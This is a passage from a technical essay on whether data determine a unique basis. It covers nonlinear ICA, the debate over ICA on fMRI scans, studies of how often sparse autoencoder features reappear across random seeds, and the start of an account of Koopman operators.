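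In ICA, the shape of the data's distribution makes some axes different from others, as ReLU does in a network layer. These axes are privileged in the sense that they can be recovered from the data, and only if x = As is a good description of how the data were generated.

### When the mixing is nonlinear

If the recordings are x = f(s), where f can be any smooth, invertible function, independence is no longer enough to determine s. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that there are always infinitely many solutions.

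A construction that Darmois published in 1952 shows why. In a group of children, age and height are dependent, but we can replace each child's height with a percentile among children of the same age. The percentiles are spread evenly at every age, so they are independent of age, and together with age they determine height. Age and percentile therefore qualify as independent components. But we could also start with height, and use each child's age percentile among children of the same height. As *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out, independence alone would let us treat any observed variable as a component. Requiring non-Gaussian components doesn't help, because we can stretch each one to have any distribution.

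Further information can restore uniqueness. In a time series, we can require each component to be independent of the others' past and future values as well as their present ones. We can also use an auxiliary variable, an observed quantity that changes how the sources are distributed. Suppose a recording has several known segments, and the variance of each source changes from segment to segment while f stays the same. The data's log-density includes a complicated term that comes from f, but because this term is the same in every segment, subtracting one segment's log-density from another's removes it and leaves linear equations. If there are more segments than dimensions, and the variances change in sufficiently different ways, these equations determine a function of each source up to a linear mixture, which ordinary ICA can then separate.

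The auxiliary variable could also be the person who produced the data or the country it came from. The result is less complete than in the linear case, since each source is determined only up to some function of itself. In the simplest models we recover only the squares of the sources, losing their signs, but the sources are no longer mixed with one another. Some researchers restrict f instead, for example by assuming each source affects only a few of the observed variables.

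Hyvärinen and colleagues note that many deep generative models have no such help. These models assume Gaussian sources and a flexible nonlinear f, so they have both the rotation problem and the one Darmois found.

### Images and brain scans

In one well-known use of ICA in neuroscience, researchers cut photographs into small patches and look for patterns that can be added together, in independent amounts, to make each patch. Most of these patterns are short edges with a particular position and orientation. Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond best to the same kind of pattern, which suggests that these cells are adapted to the statistics of natural scenes.

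The resemblance is weaker evidence that the visual cortex performs ICA. Photographs aren't sums of independent sources, since objects hide whatever is behind them. Sparse coding, which builds each patch from as few patterns as possible, also produces edges. Hyvärinen and colleagues consider the two methods almost the same, except that sparse coding allows for noise and for more components than dimensions, a case that needs its own uniqueness theorems. So we can't tell from the edges whether independence or sparsity is the important property.

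ICA is also widely used to find networks in functional MRI (fMRI) scans, which track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The model treats the activity at time t in voxel v as a sum of maps, each with its own time course:

X(t, v) = M₁(t)C₁(v) + M₂(t)C₂(v) + …

The map C₁ shows how strongly each voxel belongs to the first network, and M₁ shows how active that network is over time. There are usually far more voxels than time points, so researchers tend to use voxels as the samples and look for maps that are independent of one another.

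If each map simply marks voxels as active or inactive, and one network covers 20% of the brain, independence requires it to cover exactly 20% of every other network too. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) point out in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* that there is no physical reason to expect this.

### How many components?

The uniqueness theorem assumes that there are as many sources as recorded signals. Researchers usually reduce fMRI data to fewer dimensions before running ICA, which then returns one component per dimension. The theorem applies separately to each number of dimensions they could choose, so it can't be used to determine which number is right.

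Pamilo, Malinen and colleagues (2012), in *Functional Subdivision of Group-ICA Results of fMRI Data Collected during Cinema Viewing*, divided scans of 15 people watching a silent film into 10, 20, 40 and 58 components. With 10 components, there was no clear sign of the sensorimotor network, which handles movement and touch. It appeared as one component out of 20, and as four out of 40 or 58. The default-mode network, which is usually most active when people are at rest, was one component out of 20, two out of 40 and five out of 58. But the networks did not always divide neatly, as one of the 40 components combined areas from two of the 20.

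Many studies use 20 or 70 components. In *ICA model order selection of task co-activation networks*, Ray, McKay and colleagues (2013) looked for a reason to prefer particular numbers, using the locations of activity reported in 8,637 experiments. They extracted between 20 and 200 components, in steps of 10, and measured how strongly each component was associated with 125 labels for tasks and mental processes. For each number of components, they grouped the labels into a tree and scored how well the tree reflected the similarities between the labels. The scores for 20 and 70 were the highest, at 0.51 and 0.52, compared with an average of 0.47. Ray and colleagues recommend 20 components for studying large networks and 70 for studying how those networks divide.

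That is a reasonable way to choose a level of detail, but it doesn't show how many networks the brain has. The score depends on the labels that researchers gave to their experiments, and the differences are small. If two quite different numbers both score well, the choice between them depends on what the researcher wants to know.

*Snowball ICA* (Hu, Waters and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which standard ICA could get the maps wrong even when it had the correct number of sources. One reason is that the initial dimension reduction can discard parts of a real signal as noise. The paper's alternative method extracts components gradually until it finds no more stable ones. The researcher doesn't have to choose the number of components in advance, but does have to decide how stable a component must be to count.

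### What repeated runs can test

ICA algorithms usually begin with a random guess and improve it step by step, so two runs on the same data can give different answers. A program called ICASSO runs the algorithm many times and clusters similar components. A component counts as stable if the members of its cluster are very similar to one another and unlike those of other clusters.

In the film study, stability fell as the number of components rose. With 10 components, all the clusters were stable. With 20, four clusters had an average internal similarity below 0.8 (identical components would score 1), and with 40, nine did. Of the 20 components, the one that best matched the standard description of the brain's attention network was unstable.

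Components that change from run to run are suspect, because they may come from the algorithm's random starting point as much as from the data. Stability is less informative, since a method can also return the same mixture of the brain's components every time.

### Independence or sparsity?

Daubechies and colleagues accepted that ICA works well on fMRI data. After studying the two most widely used algorithms, InfoMax and FastICA, they argued that these succeed by finding sparse maps, in which only a few voxels are active, rather than independent ones.

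Daubechies and colleagues began with simulated maps of 100 × 100 voxels, each with a rectangular active area, and asked the algorithms to separate two mixtures of them. In one test the active areas covered 15% and 20% of the voxels and overlapped by exactly the amount that independence requires, and both algorithms failed. When the researchers moved one rectangle to remove the overlap, the maps became dependent, but both algorithms succeeded. With rectangles covering 4% and 5% of the voxels, both succeeded whatever the overlap.

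They also scanned three people looking at flashing checkerboard wedges. Scans with only one wedge showed which areas the algorithms ought to find, and they did not find them noticeably better when the overlap between wedges made the maps independent. The algorithms usually did better when the analysis included more of the brain beyond the visual areas, which made the active areas a smaller fraction of the region analyzed.

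Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* (2013) that the simulations had broken a different assumption. The standard settings of both algorithms suit sources whose distribution has a single peak and long tails. In the failed test, the active and inactive voxels formed two separate peaks, and the excess kurtosis was close to zero, the value for a Gaussian.

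To test this explanation, they repeated the simulations with sources that were always independent and added a case with a very large active area. They also tried ICA-EBM, an algorithm which adapts to many kinds of distribution. The last three columns of the table give the separation error, which is 0 for a perfect result. Calhoun and colleagues consider anything below 0.1 good.

| Active area | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | InfoMax | ICA-EBM |
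|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The flexible algorithm did well in every case. When Calhoun and colleagues changed InfoMax's setting to suit distributions with short tails, its error fell from 0.92 to 0.03 for the large areas but rose from 0.02 to 0.95 for the small ones. This is strong evidence that the original failures occurred because the algorithms didn't suit the distributions.

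They also argue that sparsity can't be the explanation, because the standard algorithms do best when the active areas are very large and almost no voxels are inactive. This is less convincing because, as they say themselves, sparsity depends on which value counts as zero, and fMRI researchers usually subtract the average first. After that subtraction, a map that marks 95% of voxels as active has a few inactive voxels that stand out from the rest, just as a map that marks 5% has a few active ones. If the maps contain only ones and zeros, both have an excess kurtosis of about 15, compared with −1.5 for a map that marks a third of the voxels.

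The same calculation weakens the conclusion that Daubechies and colleagues drew from the checkerboards. Adding inactive voxels makes a map sparser, but it also gives its distribution the longer tails that the standard algorithms need, so the experiment can't show which of the two changes explains the result. But Calhoun and colleagues did not reanalyse those scans, and their new simulations did not include dependent sources. They accept that ICA can sometimes separate sources that are not strictly independent, and say that specialists already knew this.

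So Calhoun and colleagues better explain why the algorithms failed in the simulations, but they don't show that the brain's networks are independent. An algorithm that searches for independent maps could still succeed on real scans because the maps are sparse.

### Three assumptions, the same scans

In *Decoding the Encoding of Functional Brain Networks*, Xie, Douglas and colleagues tested which of the assumptions gives the most useful description. They used 304 scans of 51 people watching videos, listening to audio cues or resting. They divided each scan into networks using ICA, sparse coding or non-negative matrix factorisation, which doesn't allow negative values. They then used a classifier to predict what the person was doing at each moment from how active each network was.

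The table gives the average accuracy for the best ICA method, two sparse coding methods and the better of two non-negative methods. It covers two classifiers, a support vector machine (SVM) and a random forest. Xie and colleagues give 0.50 as the accuracy of guessing.

| Method | 20 networks, SVM | 20 networks, random forest | 50 networks, SVM | 50 networks, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastICA | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
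| Sparse coding (K-SVD) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Sparse coding (L1) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Non-negative factorisation | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Xie and colleagues suggest that sparse coding may come closer to the brain's underlying processes. K-SVD, which limits each voxel to eight networks, did slightly better than FastICA in all four columns. But L1, which penalises the total strength of a voxel's contributions, was the best method with one classifier and worse than FastICA with the other. Because the ranking depends on the classifier, it can't simply measure how close each method comes to the brain's processes. Sparser maps were also associated with higher accuracy, but this association disappeared once the analysis controlled for the tissue types in each map.

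The results are evidence against using the non-negative methods to prepare data for these classifiers. They give little reason to choose between independence and sparsity, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that classifier accuracy can't confirm or refute any particular hypothesis about how the brain works.

### When the assumptions are only roughly true

Hyvärinen and Oja say that independence "need not be exactly true in practice", but the theorem covers only sources that are exactly independent. Whether ICA still finds the right axes for other sources depends on how they depart from independence.

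A search for the least Gaussian directions can find the true brain networks even when they are dependent. For example, two networks might never be active at the same time. If each is active 5% of the time, taking the values 1 and −1 equally often when active and 0 otherwise, the excess kurtosis is 17 along the true axes and only 7 at 45° to them, so the search finds the true networks. These networks are only slightly dependent, because two independent networks with this much activity would be active together only 0.25% of the time.

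If each network is active half the time, one of them is always active, and the pairs of values are the four in the earlier example: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The excess kurtosis is −1 along the true axes and −2 at 45°, so the search picks the wrong directions. Along the 45° axes, the four points have coordinates of ±0.71, in all four combinations and with equal probability. These signals are exactly independent, so they meet all the conditions of the theorem, but each is a mixture of the two networks.

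## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

Standard ICA returns at most one component per dimension, so it can't separate features that outnumber the dimensions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can, in principle, because they reconstruct activations from a dictionary with more features than dimensions and rely on sparsity instead of independence. Many researchers hoped that SAEs would find the features a language model really uses. A simple test is to train a second SAE on the same activations and check whether it learns the same features.

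### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature strengths f. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get an approximation of x, written x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the directions of the features, and the two b's are constant offsets. The function σ is often ReLU, so strengths can't be negative. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many activation vectors:

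|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, pushes most of the strengths to zero. TopK SAEs keep the k largest strengths for each input and set the rest to zero, instead of using this penalty.

SAEs normally keep every direction at length 1 so that training can't lower the L1 penalty just by rescaling. This also fixes each feature's scale. If the data determined the features completely, two SAEs could differ only in the order of their features.

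The analyst chooses the layer, the text that produces the activations, the number of features (the width) and the sparsity (set through λ or k). The analyst also chooses the random seed, which sets the starting weights, but this choice is arbitrary. A feature that appears with one seed but not with another is hard to regard as a fact about the model.

### When sparse features are unique

Sparse coding, like ICA, has a uniqueness theorem. Suppose every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most k features from a dictionary of m. Hillar and Sommer proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) that, given enough varied examples, any dictionary of m features that rebuilds the data equally sparsely must match the original, up to order and scale. The main condition is that no two combinations of k features produce the same vector.

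If k is 1, every activation vector lies along a single feature, so we can read the features directly off the data. If k is 2, each pair of features spans a plane, and a feature is the line where the planes that contain it cross. The condition ensures that these planes don't cross anywhere else.

The proof needs a great many examples. One version uses k + 1 random examples for every possible set of k features. For an SAE with 16,384 features and k = 64, that comes to more than 10¹⁸⁰. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals* (2016) extends the guarantee to noisy data, where the recovered features are close to the originals instead of identical.

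SAEs don't meet these conditions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, name three problems:

- Strengths can't be negative, so SAEs often learn two nearly opposite features where one would do. Such a pair violates the condition, since adding equal amounts of both gives almost nothing.
- Nobody knows whether the rest of a learned dictionary satisfies the condition, and checking every combination of features is impractical.
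- The encoder multiplies by one matrix and applies a simple function. Finding the best sparse description of a vector is a much harder problem, even when the dictionary is already known.

SAEs also leave some reconstruction error, whereas the original theorem assumes none.

Even a perfectly stable dictionary can leave the feature strengths ambiguous, as in the earlier example where (3, 1) had two equally sparse descriptions. Nelson and colleagues use a dictionary with the same weakness to prove that two encoders can share a decoder and reconstruct equally well, yet activate different features for the same input.

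They also prove that two SAEs must find nearly the same features, up to order and sign, if their reconstruction errors are low, the features that occur together are close to perpendicular, and the data contain enough different combinations and strengths of features. While checking the proof in Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they found that their original condition on the variety of the data was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

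### Two seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the seed. They matched the two SAEs' features one-to-one, making the matched directions as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each (an angle of about 46° or less).

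Two SAEs trained on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30% of their features. For an MLP in the much smaller Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42%.

Random directions in spaces this large are nearly perpendicular, so a 46° threshold is stricter than it may seem. Most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly unrelated, so the result doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

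Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had convincing explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. So a feature with a clear explanation may not reappear when the SAE is retrained, and a single SAE probably misses many features that a person would find meaningful.

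Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function's many local minima, which lead training from different starting points to different solutions. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a universal list of features.

### Changing the width

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). Researchers can test uniqueness by comparing SAEs trained with different random seeds. Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different widths.

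Their first method, SAE stitching, moves features from a wide SAE into a narrow one:

1. Train two SAEs of different widths on the same layer.
2. For each feature in the wide SAE, find the most similar decoder direction in the narrow one. If the cosine is below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2), call the feature novel.
3. Add the novel features to the narrow SAE one at a time, and measure the reconstruction error.
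4. Swap the remaining features, in groups, for the similar ones in the narrow SAE.

Simply adding the remaining features would usually make the reconstruction worse, because the narrow SAE would then represent the same information twice. Adding the novel features usually improved it, so they captured information the narrow SAE had missed. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure", while the closest features in an SAE with 768 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. Both SAEs had larger errors on text where this feature was active, but the narrow SAE's error increased twice as much.

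The reconstruction error kept falling up to the widest SAE, which had 98,304 features, so the dictionary didn't look complete at any width tested.

The second method gives a reason to doubt that a wide enough SAE would contain every basic feature. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A wider one can use nine, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, although they contain no new information.

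Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training an SAE on another SAE's features. The steps were:

1. Take the 49,152 decoder directions of a wide GPT-2 SAE, and treat each direction as if it were an activation vector.
2. Train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, to rebuild these directions from 2,304 "meta-features", using about four for each.
3. Label each meta-feature by looking at what the original features that use it have in common.

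A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. To check the labels, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked which of five features they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar width.

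This is good evidence that many features of wide SAEs aren't atomic, but it doesn't show that the meta-features are. Researchers also have to choose the meta-SAE's width and sparsity, much as they choose the number of ICA components in brain imaging, which determines how finely brain networks are divided. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variation among the original directions, so "Einstein" may be partly a combination of simpler features and partly something specific to Einstein.

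### How often each feature returns

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs to estimate how likely each feature is to reappear. Comparing only two SAEs gives one number for the whole dictionary. All 96 were TopK SAEs with 16,384 features and k = 64, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, with the same data in the same order. A feature's reappearance probability is the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contain a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

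The average probability was about 0.75. Most features returned in nearly every SAE, a smaller group returned in almost none, and relatively few lay in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its probability of returning is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. By these definitions, about half of the features were stable and 8–10% were unstable.

Stable and unstable features responded to different things. Automatic explanations of unstable features often mentioned spelling, such as words beginning with "Tor" or "Div". Explanations of stable features were more likely to mention phrases, grammatical roles or topics, such as reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their explanations alone with 88% accuracy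 on a balanced set of 100.

The researchers tested how much each group matters by deleting features from the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much worse it became. They also put the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next word or word fragment. Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers deleted four of them for every stable one. Deleting the unstable features still had a much smaller effect on both measures.

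The features that contribute most by both measures are also the most likely to reappear with a different seed, so the disagreement between seeds is less alarming than the count of shared features alone suggests. But these measures are averages over ordinary text, and a feature that matters only on rare inputs would hardly affect them.

### Four features on a circle

Although the individual unstable features differed between SAEs, they covered roughly the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also captured much of the variation among another's, so the unstable features were not simply noise.

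For example, suppose some activations are spread evenly round a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has four features, pointing right, up, left and down. Every point on the circle is an exact weighted sum of two neighbouring features. The point (0.6, 0.8), for instance, is 0.6 of "right" plus 0.8 of "up".

Turning all four features by 45° makes the same point 0.99 of one feature plus 0.14 of its neighbour. The reconstruction is still exact and uses two features. The L1 penalty is lower for this point, because the strengths add up to 1.13 instead of 1.4, but it is higher for others, and the average over the circle is 1.27 either way. Any other angle gives the same exact reconstruction and average penalty, so which four features an SAE learns depends on the seed. The features of every SAE would span the plane that contains the circle, but no single feature would mean anything on its own.

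The ambiguity arises because the activations are spread evenly around the circle. If they clustered at four points instead, the SAE could align a feature with each cluster and describe every activation with one feature rather than two. As with ICA, the distribution of the data determines whether there are special axes to find.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features that pointed in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time. The features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, though the SAEs found similar planes.

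In GPT-2, the shared regions have many more dimensions than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate that groups of unstable features effectively occupy 450–500 of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large groups of stable features. Features from different training runs can still differ a lot within 450–500 dimensions, so knowing that such a region recurs is much less informative than knowing that a plane does. The researchers say their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises in this way.

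The usual test can also count features as stable when their positions on the circle are arbitrary. If we rotate the four features by any angle, each new one lies within 45° of an old one, so the cosine is always at least 0.707. All four would therefore pass a threshold of 0.7.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked whether this kind of false match is common in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and compared both the directions of matched features and when they were active. Half of the stable features had an activity correlation of at least 0.90 with their match. Two features 45° apart on the circle would have a correlation of only 0.59, so most of these matches seem genuine.

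Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded parts of the dictionary were more likely than isolated ones to reappear when training was repeated with a different seed. They had expected features with many close neighbours to be the least stable, which would follow if seeds disagreed mainly because features can rotate within a shared region. Ranking features by crowding alone placed a random stable feature above a random unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% when ranking by how often features were active. Rotation within a shared region may therefore explain some of the instability, but probably not most of it.

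### Does better training solve the problem?

Published estimates of how many features SAEs share across random seeds vary widely. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports the lowest, less than 2% for ordinary SAEs.

| Study | Activations | Features per SAE | What has to match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
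| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 33,000 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder | 75% on average |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 8,192 | Decoder, in both other SAEs | 64% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 16,384 | Encoder and decoder | Under 2% |

Requiring the encoders to match as well makes the test stricter, but this can't fully explain the difference. The last two rows concern the same layer of the same model, and fewer than 10% of the features matched even when Jedryszek and Crook compared only the decoders. Much of the difference must come from how the researchers trained their SAEs. All the seed experiments whose data order we know kept that order fixed, which probably makes the SAEs easier to match, as Lim and colleagues point out.

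Longer training makes features more stable, up to a point. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million words and word fragments to 76% after a billion. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

Stability also depends on sparsity. Lim and colleagues found that 64% of features were stable with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but only 3% with k = 256. SAEs with an L1 penalty are more repeatable than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of the features in these SAEs were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but the SAEs explained 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. The effect of width is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs agreed less. Gerasimov and colleagues found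 that quadrupling the width cut the unstable share from 22% to 9% for an early layer of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% for a middle layer of Pythia-160M.

Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the squares of the SAE's weights. The shared fraction of surviving features rose from under 2% to about 35%, but most features didn't survive training. At k = 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 were left, so the number of shared features rose from fewer than 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by shrinking the dictionary, and they haven't compared it with an ordinary SAE of that smaller size. The surviving features were more useful for steering the model. Among those with a valid explanation, adding a feature to the residual stream changed the model's text in the expected way 13% of the time, compared with 6% without the penalty.

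**Meeting the theorem's conditions.** Nelson and colleagues changed the SAE to fix the three problems they had identified. They allowed features to have negative strengths, penalised features that were active together without being nearly perpendicular, and gave the encoder several steps instead of one. They measured agreement between two SAEs by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in either. On artificial data with independent random features, the three changes together raised this score from 0.11 to 0.997.

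On Pythia-160M, the ordinary TopK SAE scored 0.40. Allowing negative strengths raised the score to 0.63, but adding the penalty lowered it to 0.53, and the better encoder lowered it further to 0.38. That last version had the smallest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training. Another possibility is that real activations don't consist of sparse features the way their artificial data do, in which case no amount of training would produce a unique answer.

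**Anchoring.** Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an SAE can reach almost zero reconstruction error without recovering any of the true features, even on data built from such features. To address this, they choose some directions in advance and penalise the SAE if its first few features stray from them. On artificial data, a TopK SAE recovered 88% of the other true features with this penalty, up from 85% without it.

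For CLIP, an image model, nobody knows the true features, so Tang and colleagues used the average activation for each labelled class of images, both as anchors and as the standard of success. With 30 anchors, the share of class averages that the SAE recovered rose from 0% to 24%. But the averages of similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, can lie close together, so a feature anchored to one may count as a match for another. The labels also come from people, so anchoring can make an SAE's features match our categories. This is useful if we want to study those categories, but it doesn't show whether the model uses them.

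Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After a little more training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. This may be the most attractive option for practical work, since it requires only extra computation. But the analyst still has to choose a width and sparsity, which were the same for all the SAEs in the pool. Some features became less repeatable during the extra training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

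Instead of choosing the sparsest dictionary, we can choose the one that lets us record the activations in the fewest bits. Sparsity only counts how many features are active. Suppose a dictionary contains features a, b and b − a. We can write a + b as one of each of the first two, or as twice a plus b − a. Both descriptions use two features, but if a usually has a strength of 1, a strength of 2 is less likely and takes more bits to record, so the first description is shorter.

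This also removes the advantage of the coloured shapes. Choosing one of nine equally likely combinations takes log₂9 ≈ 3.17 bits, and choosing one of three colours and one of three shapes takes the same number, 2 × log₂3. The list of features is also shorter, with six entries instead of nine. For the circle, however, description length doesn't favour one set of four features over another, because any rotation leaves the distribution of their strengths unchanged.

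Another approach adds a penalty based on the Koopman operator, so that training also takes into account how features change from layer to layer.

### SAEs on untrained networks

According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that SAEs can yield plausible features even from an untrained transformer with random weights. This control experiment weakens a common argument for SAE features, which is that they make so much sense.

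Gerasimov and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2. They trained SAEs on the normal model and on a copy with random weights, and asked a language model to explain each feature. They scored each explanation by how well it predicted which passages would activate the feature. Many explanations of the random network's features received high scores.

Even a network with random weights usually turns different words into different activation vectors, so an SAE can find features that respond to particular words, and a language model can describe those features accurately. An accurate description of a feature may therefore reveal nothing about what the network has learned.

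Stability did distinguish the two networks. The trained GPT-2 kept a large set of stable features across a wide range of matching thresholds, while most of the random network's stable features disappeared. So a trained model's stable features depend on its training, not just on the SAE. But they may still be mixtures of simpler features, like the combinations in wide SAEs.

### Do different models share SAE features?

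If unrelated models had the same SAE features, it would be harder to dismiss those features as products of the method. Lan and colleagues (2024, cited in Lim et al.) found that SAE feature spaces are similar across language models, especially in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues (cited in Gerasimov et al.) matched individual features between models with different architectures.

Such comparisons have to use a measure such as whether two features are active on the same text. They can't use the angle between the features' directions, because the directions belong to different spaces. Similar spaces are also weaker evidence than matching features. Two models could both contain the circle, with every point on it arranged the same way, while their SAEs divided it into different features.

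A failure to match is equally hard to interpret. If two SAEs trained on the same model share only 30% of their features, low overlap between SAEs trained on different models may be due more to the SAEs than to the models. A crosscoder can avoid this problem by reconstructing the activations of several layers or models from one shared dictionary. But even on artificial data with known features, a crosscoder trained by Tang and colleagues recovered only 56% of them, compared with 85% for a TopK SAE.

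Lim and colleagues provide evidence that stable features have similar statistics in different models, whether or not they represent the same things. They trained a classifier to predict which features of a Pythia-70M SAE would be stable, using six measurements from a single training run, including crowding and how often the feature was active. On SAEs for Pythia models up to six times larger, it worked almost as well as classifiers trained on those SAEs directly. After they rescaled the measurements, it also worked on GPT-2, though less well.

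## Do the dynamics from layer to layer single out a basis?

ICA and SAEs treat activations as a collection of separate vectors, usually from a single layer. But a network also turns the vector at each layer into the vector at the next. A description that simplifies this process might have a better claim to belong to the network than one that only compresses the vectors well. Mathematicians in one field look for such descriptions by finding quantities that change in the simplest possible way at each step.

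### Quantities with a fixed rate of change

Suppose the state of a system is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, which change at each step by the rule

x₁ → 0.9x₁

x₂ → 0.5x₂ + 0.31x₁².

The system moves from (1, 2) to (0.9, 1.31) and then to about (0.81, 0.91). The first number, x₁, always shrinks by 10%, but the second, x₂, shrinks by 34.5% and then by 30.8%. The difference x₂ − x₁² halves at every step, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25.

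Any function of the state, such as x₂ − x₁², is an observable. In the 1930s, Bernard Koopman proposed studying how observables change instead of following the state itself. The Koopman operator, K, turns an observable g into a new observable, Kg, whose present value is the value that g will have one step later. If F is the rule that moves the system from one state to the next, then

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x)).

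K is linear even if F isn't, because the next value of g + h is always the next value of g plus the next value of h. The drawback is that K acts on functions, and even a system of two numbers has infinitely many independent functions.

An eigenfunction is an observable that K merely multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. In the example, x₁ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.9, and x₂ − x₁² is one with eigenvalue 0.5. A quantity with eigenvalue 1 stays constant, and one with an eigenvalue above 1 grows. *Koopman operator theory* (Mezić, Cortés and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the product of two eigenfunctions is another eigenfunction, whose eigenvalue is the product of theirs. So x₁² is also an eigenfunction, with eigenvalue 0.9² = 0.81.

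### Closed dictionaries

A computer can't work with every possible function, so researchers choose a finite dictionary. A dictionary is closed, or invariant, if the next value of each member is a weighted sum of the members' present values. The dictionary {x₁, x₂, x₁²} is closed:

next x₁ = 0.9x₁

next x₂ = 0.5x₂ + 0.31x₁²

next x₁² = 0.81x₁².

These three linear equations describe the nonlinear system exactly. Their weights form a matrix A, with eigenvalues 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81.

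We could also use the dictionary {x₁, p, q}, where p = x₂ + x₁² and q = x₂ − x₁². It has the same span but a different matrix, since the next value of p is 0.81p − 0.31q and the next value of q is 0.5q. The eigenvalues are still 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. In general, a change of basis T replaces A with TAT⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues.

Within a closed span like this one, the dynamics single out a basis if the eigenvalues are all different, because each eigenvalue then has only one eigenfunction, up to scale. The eigenfunctions x₁, x₂ − x₁² and x₁² then form a basis that is unique up to order and scale. ICA leaves the same ambiguity, but this argument doesn't require independence or sparsity.

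### Leaving out a function

Researchers often don't know the rule and have to estimate A from data. The standard method is extended dynamic mode decomposition (EDMD):

1. Record many states, each with the state that follows it.
2. Calculate every function in the dictionary for both states in each pair.
3. Find the matrix that best predicts the later values from the earlier ones, by least squares.
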